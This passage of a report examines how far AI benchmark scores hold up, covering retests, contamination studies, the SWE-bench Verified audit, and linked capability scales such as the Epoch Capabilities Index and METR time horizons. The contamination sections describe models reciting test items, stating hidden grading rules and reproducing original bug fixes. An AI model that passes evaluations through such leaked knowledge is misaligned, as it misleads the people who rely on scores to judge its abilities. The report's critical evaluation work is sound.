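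On the new Wikipedia questions, the systems' scores differed from their original ones by only 1.5 points on average. This is strong evidence that years of tuning systems to the same test had not inflated the results much. On the Amazon reviews, the systems lost an average of 17.4 points and the people lost 3.0. The reviews were therefore slightly harder to read, but most of the systems' drop occurred because their skill at answering questions about encyclopedia articles only partly carried over to the reviews.

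### New photographs and new arithmetic

To retest ImageNet systems, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). With one guess per photograph, systems lost 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With five guesses, the best one fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues said was equal to about five years of progress.

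They doubted that the systems had adapted to the old photographs, because the newest systems had had the most opportunity to adapt but lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. They could also recover nearly the original scores by choosing only the easiest of their new photographs, so the new set was a little harder for machines. It was not harder for people. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trained five people on the task and found that they were equally accurate on the old and new photographs. When the researchers scored more carefully, allowing several correct labels per photograph, only the latest systems of 2020 matched the best of the five people.

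Later systems scored higher on the new photographs too, but the gains were gradual. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 36 models averaged 72% on them, about the same as the best system in the 2019 study.

GSM8K is a set of primary-school word problems on which top models already scored above 95%. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems without help from AI. The new problems matched the originals in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, test-takers solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were no harder.

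Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The models most likely to generate the text of the old problems tended to drop the most, which suggests that they had memorized part of the test. But the leading models of 2024 lost little or nothing. Even Phi-2, a small model with a 6% drop, solved more than half of the new problems, which it can't have seen. Zhang and colleagues suspected that strong models had learned enough arithmetic that any memorized answers didn't matter. They noted that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have kept the test out of only that model's training data.

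| Retest | Change for AI systems | Change for people |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with a random misleading sentence | −29 points | −3.4 points |
| SQuAD questions on *New York Times* articles | −3.8 points | −0.1 points |
| SQuAD questions on Reddit posts | −14.0 points | −2.9 points |
| SQuAD questions on Amazon reviews | −17.4 points | −3.0 points |
| New ImageNet photographs | −11 to −14 points | None |
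| New GSM8K-style problems | From about none to −8% | Slightly better |

### Questions chosen because a model failed

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) is a much harder retest of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. Like Dynabench, it collected statements from people trying to fool a current model, in three rounds that each used a stronger model than the last. The test contains only statements that fooled the model and passed a check by other people.

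BERT, the model that the writers were trying to fool in the first round, therefore scored zero on that round by design. RoBERTa, a stronger model that those writers had not targeted, gives a fairer result. After training on the two standard benchmarks, it scored 90.8% on one of them, MNLI, and 47.6% on the first-round statements, where guessing would give 33%. The test kept only a minority of the statements that people wrote. In the third round, fewer than 9% both fooled the model and passed the check.

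Adversarial NLI stayed difficult for longer than the benchmarks it was meant to improve on. *Lost in Inference* (2024) reports that it still challenged the largest models tested, including Llama 3.1 405B, and showed almost no sign of contamination. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) gives scores of 71.4% for GPT-4o, 63.6% for Mistral Large 3 and 57.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The scoring method differs between models, so comparing each model's scores on Adversarial NLI and MNLI is safer than ranking the models. All three scored 10 to 17 points lower on Adversarial NLI, while RoBERTa's gap across the three rounds was about 60 points. Some of the improvement is real, and some of it arises because the writers in the later rounds targeted RoBERTa rather than the newer models.

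The 2026 paper also removed all the nouns from the questions. The three models kept 36% to 56% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only about a quarter on Adversarial NLI. A system can apparently get a fair number of MNLI questions right even when the text no longer shows what they are about.

Another drawback of selecting questions that models get wrong is that it collects faulty questions along with hard ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* measured this on the new ImageNet photographs. The 36 models scored 23% on photographs selected because other models had failed on them, but 45% when the researchers counted only those with verified labels. Nie and colleagues reduced this problem by having people check each statement, but many makers of hard tests can't afford to.

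### Better systems usually stay better

Several of these retests support the charts in one respect, because systems that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. On ImageNet, each percentage point gained on the original photographs came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. On SQuAD, each point gained on the original test came with 1.0 points on *New York Times* articles and 1.4 on Amazon reviews. Researchers who competed for years on a fixed set of questions were therefore building systems that were better in general, and the gap between old and new scores was shrinking on ImageNet and the Amazon reviews.

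Xiao and Cheng found the same for language models. They ranked 47 public models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, by their answers to the original questions and then to reworded ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 would mean they were identical, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect cheating, because a model that researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions dropped 17 places on the reworded versions. Xiao and Cheng concluded that contamination among public models is mostly uniform, so it raises all their scores without changing the order.

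If every system's score is five points too high, the ranking is still right, and a company can use it to choose between two models. But on a chart with a human line, the systems will cross the line too early, because the human score is not inflated.

As with errors in the human baseline, a retest shifts the crossing date most where scores rose slowly. On the standard ImageNet test, systems passed the human baseline of 94.9% in February 2015. On the new photographs, the best system in the 2019 study scored about 90% with five guesses. People do equally well on both sets, so the crossing on the new photographs would have come at least three years later. On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, the best score rose from 49% to 87.7% between May and December 2024. Subtracting 15 points from every score, about what models lost on MaxxBench, would have delayed the crossing by roughly three months.

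Correcting for drops of similar size would therefore add years to the lifetimes of old benchmarks but only months to those of recent ones. The trend towards shorter lifetimes would remain and might even look stronger. This conclusion does not hold if contamination is getting worse, because part of the recent rise in scores would then be memorization.

### Contamination in 2026

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* argues that contamination is getting worse. Its most direct evidence comes from base models, which developers have trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test with the correct answers, none of which were in its input. In one of these questions, it reproduced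 a spelling mistake from the original.

The researchers used a strict standard, counting a question as reproduced only if the whole question and answer matched. ERNIE reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, 80% of GSM8K, 35% of GPQA's main set, 7% of MMLU and none of MATH-500. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K. When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points. A model's score on a test isn't meaningful if it can recite most of the test, but this correction is deliberately harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved many of the reproduced questions without having seen them.

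The researchers also looked for leaked grading rules in Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't mention vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. The model stated apparent hidden rules while working on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

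These findings are serious for the particular models tested, but they only weakly support a general acceleration. The before-and-after comparison covers one pair of models from one developer, with one attempt per task and an automatic judge. Two of the four base models were nearly free of contamination. Akhtar and colleagues also found that hiding a benchmark's test questions didn't prevent saturation, which would be surprising if leaked questions were the main reason for high scores.

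### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real bugs and feature requests, had some errors that raised scores and others that lowered them. OpenAI, which had created the set, stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

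The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In about a third of the audited problems, the tests required details that a programmer couldn't have known. One required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix under another name would fail. In about another fifth, the tests checked for features that the description left out. These flaws make scores too low, because a fix that matches the description can still fail.

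The same audit found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, which inflates their scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. A model that remembers the original fix can also supply the name that the faulty test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned an unstated parameter that it associated with a later version of the software.

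The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were hardest for o3, and amounts to 82 of the full 500, or about 16%. A flawless programmer with no inside knowledge who failed all 82 would score about 84%. Remembering the answers to 31 of them would add about 6 points. The best published score had also risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The audit therefore casts serious doubt on the latest gains, but not on the much larger rise before them.

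The other 362 problems may contain flaws too, and models may have memorized some of the sound ones, so neither correction is complete. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on its own runs of the test, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10%.

### Benchmark names and real work

The label "Reading comprehension" on a chart's SQuAD curve covers far more than the test measures. In the first version of SQuAD, the passage always contains the answer in words the system can copy. The system never has to notice that a passage doesn't answer the question, combine two documents or judge whether the writer is right. A person who does well on SQuAD can probably do those things too, because people usually learn them together. When Miller and colleagues tested systems on product reviews, even the best scored well below people.

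Newer systems read much better than that, but their abilities are still uneven. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but also a score of 50.1% on a test of reading analogue clocks, on which people scored 90.1%. A chart with one curve for "mathematics" and another for "understanding images" would hide that contrast.

Models' abilities are also uneven within mathematics. The Decoder's *AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* describes SOOHAK, a benchmark for which 64 mathematicians wrote new problems. It includes 99 problems with missing assumptions or contradictions, on which a model earns credit only by pointing out the flaw. None of the models tested reached 50%. Larger models and longer reasoning improved scores on ordinary problems, but did not improve detection of the flawed ones as much. Most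 mathematics benchmarks don't test this skill, which a mathematician would consider part of the job.

Evidence from software development suggests that even a real AI skill may change the final output less than expected. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* The coding benchmarks could still be right, because writing code is only one step in making software. A team that writes it nearly three times as fast still has to decide what to build, review the changes and fix what breaks. Downloads did not rise to match the additional software, so much of it may have found few users.

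## Speed of progress on measures that link benchmarks together

Retests show whether a score holds up on similar questions, but to compare the speed of progress on two benchmarks, a reader also has to know whether ten points gained on one represent as much improvement as ten points on the other. Schools have the same problem when a pupil gets 70% on a reading test for nine-year-olds and, two years later, 70% on a test for eleven-year-olds. The pupil has learned something, but the two scores don't show how much.

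Test makers deal with this by linking, which means using shared questions or shared test-takers to place scores from different tests on one scale. They might put the same 20 questions in both reading tests, or have one class take both. If the younger pupils get 40% of the shared questions right and the older pupils get 70%, the test makers can estimate the difference in reading ability between the two groups, and from that how much harder the second test is.

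Charts of benchmark scores against a human baseline don't link the benchmarks to each other. MNIST and MMLU have no questions in common, and no program that read handwritten digits in 2000 could have been tested on a law exam. The human baselines don't connect the tests either, because different people took each one. Language models make linking possible because the same model can be tested on dozens of benchmarks.

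### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one overall score. They collected 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible combinations, and assumed that every result follows the same formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

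C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured in the same units. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

The remaining symbol, α (alpha), is the benchmark's slope. When α is high, the questions are similar in difficulty, so a small improvement can take a model from failing almost all of them to passing almost all of them. A benchmark with a low α mixes easy and hard questions, so scores rise gradually as models improve.

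Suppose three benchmarks all have an α of 1. One model scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the medium one, which puts the medium one 2.2 units higher. Another model scores 90% on the medium benchmark and 50% on the hard one, which puts the hard one another 2.2 units higher. The hard benchmark is therefore 4.4 units above the easy one, even if no model took both. Ho and colleagues' program does this for all the results at once, adjusting every C, D and α until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The program doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise over time.

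The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a benchmark that tests understanding of what pronouns refer to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in its published index, so one of the paper's units is about 24 index points.

A single number fits the results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores. The exceptions are mostly grouped by company. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken, several Claude models do worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models do better.

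### How long a benchmark should last

The formula makes it possible to calculate a benchmark's lifetime when AI improves at a constant speed. Let capability rise by v units a year. A model scores 5% when α(C − D) is −2.94, and 90% when it is 2.20. To get from one score to the other, α(C − D) has to rise by 5.14, and it rises by αv each year. The time this takes is:

years from 5% to 90% = 5.14 / (αv)

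Ho and colleagues estimate v at 0.55 units a year for the best models since 2023. At that speed, a benchmark with an α of 2 lasts 4.7 years. One with an α of 4, which covers half as wide a range of difficulty, lasts 2.3 years.

| Years since the best model scored 5% | Score when α = 2 | Score when α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 14% | 32% |
| 2 | 32% | 81% |
| 3 | 59% | 97% |
| 4 | 81% | Over 99% |
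| 5 | 93% | Over 99% |

On a chart with a human baseline, the second curve would look like a breakthrough, although the models improved at the same speed in both columns.

The charts begin at a starting score and end at a human baseline, rather than at 5% and 90%. In odds (right answers for every wrong one), the calculation becomes:

years to the human line = ln(human odds / starting odds) / (αv)

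Here ln is the natural logarithm. This time can get shorter because the best system starts closer to people, because the test covers a narrower range of difficulty, or because AI is improving faster. The charts show only the result of the division. Ho and colleagues warn that many benchmarks saturating in quick succession can mislead readers, because readers don't know the benchmarks' slopes or relative difficulty.

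Newer benchmarks seem to cover narrower ranges. In the data behind the ECI, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones, or about twice as steep without a setting in the program that keeps slopes small. If v is constant, slopes 1.5 times as steep would cut benchmark lifetimes by a third, and slopes twice as steep would halve them.

### The speed-up of 2024

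AI progress has sped up on the linked scale too. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the scores of the best models. The bend fell in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a 1.95-fold increase. When they added sparser data going back to 2019, they found a similar increase of about 1.7-fold in mid-2024.

Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, and it still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. A detected acceleration is therefore weak evidence by itself, and they recommend treating it as a reason to investigate further.

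Epoch AI has since repeated the analysis with newer data. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% increase in the rate of progress, also in April 2024, and its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the rates as about 8 index points a year before that date and 15 after it. The speed-up began at about the same time as the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

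With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and other models, and found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year and the best of the others by 6. There was also a one-off jump when the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Their line started more than 4 points above the other, which is about nine months of progress at the other models' rate.

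The 6 points a year is an average of two very different years. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best model of February 2024, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 126.5. Over the following year, the best score among models without reasoning rose 11 points to 137.6. GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it came out, and other developers took about a year to catch up. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130. Some of the contrast between the two lines therefore comes from starting the older one at GPT-4.

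METR measures progress differently. It times skilled people on software tasks that range from seconds of work to many hours, and then has AI models try the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The formula is close to the ECI's:

chance of success = σ(α(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's time horizon. Every model attempts all the tasks, so METR doesn't have to link separate tests that each cover only some of the models.

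METR originally found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, found a doubling time of 89 days on data since 2024. Epoch AI found a smaller change in METR's data, a 40% acceleration in October 2024. The size of the speed-up depends on the version of the data and the periods compared.

METR's measure reveals little about the most recent models. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because its collection has too few tasks that long. Time horizons therefore can't show whether progress has sped up again since spring 2026.

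The ECI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall in benchmark lifetimes around 2024 came from faster AI progress. If slopes became 1.5 times as steep and progress 1.95 times as fast, lifetimes would fall by about two-thirds. Faster progress would account for roughly three-fifths of that fall on a logarithmic scale, where the two effects add up, or about half if slopes doubled. This assumes that newer tests start as far from the human line, in odds, as older ones did. The program also estimates slopes and capabilities together, so an error in one affects the other.

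TIME stated in 2023, in one of the best-known charts, that the rate at which AI surpasses people at new tasks was increasing, but the linked measures show the speed-up only in 2024. These measures can't test the older comparison, in which systems took decades to match people at handwriting recognition but only a year on GLUE. The ECI goes back only to December 2021, and Epoch AI advises caution with its estimates from before 2023.

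### One faster period or ever faster progress

A one-time speed-up and a continuing acceleration lead to very different forecasts. If the best ECI score rises by a steady 14 points a year, it gains 70 points in five years. If the yearly gain starts at 14 points and grows by half each year, the score gains about 185 points over the same period.

Progress since September 2024 looks steady so far. The best score rose from 136.6 that month to 150 in August 2025, a rate of 14.8 points a year, and then to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of 14.9. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, scored 167 according to Epoch AI. The existing trend line was at about 165, and the difference is well within the normal scatter.

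Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted later models. On the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics questions, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line was two to three times as steep. But several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well, and two years of data can't rule them out. A moderate change in speed would also be easy to miss, because the 90% interval for a leading model is about 6 points wide.

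If progress sped up once and then stayed steady, the lifetimes of benchmarks with the same slope and starting gap should have fallen once and then levelled off. Any further shortening would have to come from differences between the tests or from a skill that is improving faster than the rest. For instance, scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3 than they had on ARC-AGI-2, while the ECI stayed on its trend.

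"Steady" also depends on the axis. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability predicts its time horizon fairly well with this formula:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of about 3 hours, so a gain of about one unit on the capability scale corresponds to a 48-fold increase in time horizon. Before the bend in April 2024, capability rose by 0.35 units a year, which corresponds to a time horizon that doubles about every six and a half months. After the bend, it rose by 0.69 units a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of a little over three months. Both doubling times are close to METR's, as expected, because the formula was fitted to METR's data.

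The logarithm of METR's time horizon is a more plausible measure of ability than the number of minutes, since the time people need for a task tends to multiply as the task gets harder. The time horizon is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6, so if minutes measured ability directly, that one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Neither the ECI nor the logarithm of the time horizon is an interval scale for ability in general, but progress on both sped up in 2024.

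### A possible artefact in both measures

The agreement between the ECI and METR may be only weak evidence that progress has accelerated. Researchers design benchmarks around the models they have, and look for questions that separate the best ones. From 2024 onwards, they produced many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are tasks that suit reasoning models. The ECI may therefore have shifted towards these models' strengths just as they were released. If so, it would show acceleration even if models were improving at a constant overall speed.

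METR's collection may have a similar break between its easier and harder tasks. The easiest quarter consists mostly of very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks. A long task is roughly a chain of short steps that all have to succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task about 35% of the time, but at 95% per step it completes the task about 60% of the time. Small improvements per step therefore produce large improvements on longer tasks. The best models moved from the short tasks to the long ones at about the time METR's trend became steeper, so some of the acceleration in both measures could come from a change in the tests.

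The assumed S-curve is a further difficulty because it treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. It also assumes that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. If scores rose with capability in a straight line instead, the first gain would be about three times as large as the second. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with a floor and a ceiling, and it fitted the results as well as the S-curve did. If each benchmark could have a curve of any rising shape, the data would give only the order of the models, and asking whether progress had accelerated would be meaningless. The same problem arises in school testing, where some methods of linking tests for different ages show children's progress slowing as they get older and others show it speeding up.

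Some of Ho and colleagues' checks help answer these objections. They removed benchmarks at random 100 times, and the typical rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set. They also compared benchmarks that AI companies report in their own publications with ones the companies don't report. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, equal to two or three months of progress, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance. These results make it unlikely that a few favoured tests produce the overall trend. They don't directly address the bend in 2024, because randomly removing benchmarks leaves a set that still shifts towards reasoning.

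A better reply uses one fixed test, where the mix of questions can't change. With α and D constant, the logarithm of the odds rises by αv a year, so its rate of increase can be compared between periods without linking benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, GPT-4o 49% in May 2024 and o3 87.7% in December 2024. After a correction for guessing, the logarithm of the odds rose by 1.5 a year in the first period and 4.1 a year in the second, which is 2.7 times as fast. This ratio is sensitive to GPT-4's score, which was only 8 points above guessing, but changing that score by 3 points in either direction still gives a ratio between about 2 and 4. The shape of the curve doesn't support the objection either, because the second period was 3.8 times as fast in percentage points.

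This makes it hard to attribute the whole speed-up of 2024 to new benchmarks. But GPQA Diamond is a single test of a kind that suits reasoning models, which arrived in the second period, so it captures their one-off jump more than any lasting change in speed. By the end of 2024, it had little room left to measure later progress. The evidence for a lasting rate of 14 or 15 points a year comes from linking benchmarks together, where the objection about new benchmarks still applies.

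Epoch AI's mathematics index is a partial check on the lasting rate of progress. It uses results on individual questions, each with its own difficulty and slope, and it contains only mathematics, so it can't have shifted from language towards mathematics. However, its newer questions are much harder than its older ones and may separate models more sharply.

The fourth measure in Epoch AI's comparison, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It is the only one of the four measures that doesn't combine different kinds of tests, which could explain the difference. Epoch AI's explanation, which also fits the result, is that developers haven't trained models for such restricted conditions. It adds that there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI also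 accepts that the acceleration may be limited to areas like programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results.

### Placing people on the scale

A linked scale could also provide a human baseline that means the same thing on every test, which the charts only appear to have. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried this in 2026 by adding five groups of people to Ho and colleagues' data as if each group were an AI model, using scores from published studies.

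| Human group | Capability | Scores used | When the best models reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 3 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 4 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 3 | 2025 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | 2 | Not reached by GPT-5, at 2.81 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 2 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The committee scored only 0.16 units above GPT-5, the strongest model in the data. At the rate of progress since 2024, models would close that gap in about three months, so later models have very probably passed the committee.

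The order of the groups looks sensible, but the Lab obtained it by leaving out 8 of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, average people ranked above the experts. Most of the average group's scores came from common-sense tests, which are easy for people but used to be hard for AI, while the experts had taken hard science tests. The program had no data showing that a chemist can also answer common-sense questions. The Lab's reason for removing the tests is fair, since different things are hard for people and for AI models, but removing them limits the scale to technical and scientific tests.

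The individual scores are weak too. One of the three scores for domain experts is the MMLU figure, which is an estimate and not a test result. One of the committee's two scores, on a finance benchmark, is the rate at which experts agreed with each other. The Lab's forecast for top performers has a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but the group consists of the best player on GeoBench and the Olympiad medallist from the MATH baseline, whose score OpenAI's o1 beat in 2024. The group's high position must therefore come mostly from GeoBench, the photograph test, so the group is a poor basis for predicting when AI will outperform the best scientists. The interval doesn't include this uncertainty.

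The Lab itself cautions that a model at the expert level on these closed-ended questions can't necessarily replace an expert at work.

A later version of this work replaces the single scale with four skills, so a person can score above a model on one and below it on another. By the summer of 2026, the best models had probably passed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. On tasks that require a model to act on its own, they were just reaching the level of skilled generalists and are forecast to pass committees of experts by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average people and are forecast to pass domain experts in spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028. The fourth skill, answering older types of question, has no forecast because hardly anyone still gives those tests to new models.

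Only 6% of the possible scores were available for this version, and the program couldn't narrow the results to one solution without extra assumptions. The researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists at every skill, and favored solutions in which each new model in a series scored higher than the one before. Even so, four of the ten runs reached a different solution from the other six. In those four, the best models were still below average people on abstract puzzles, but about to overtake every human group at acting on their own.
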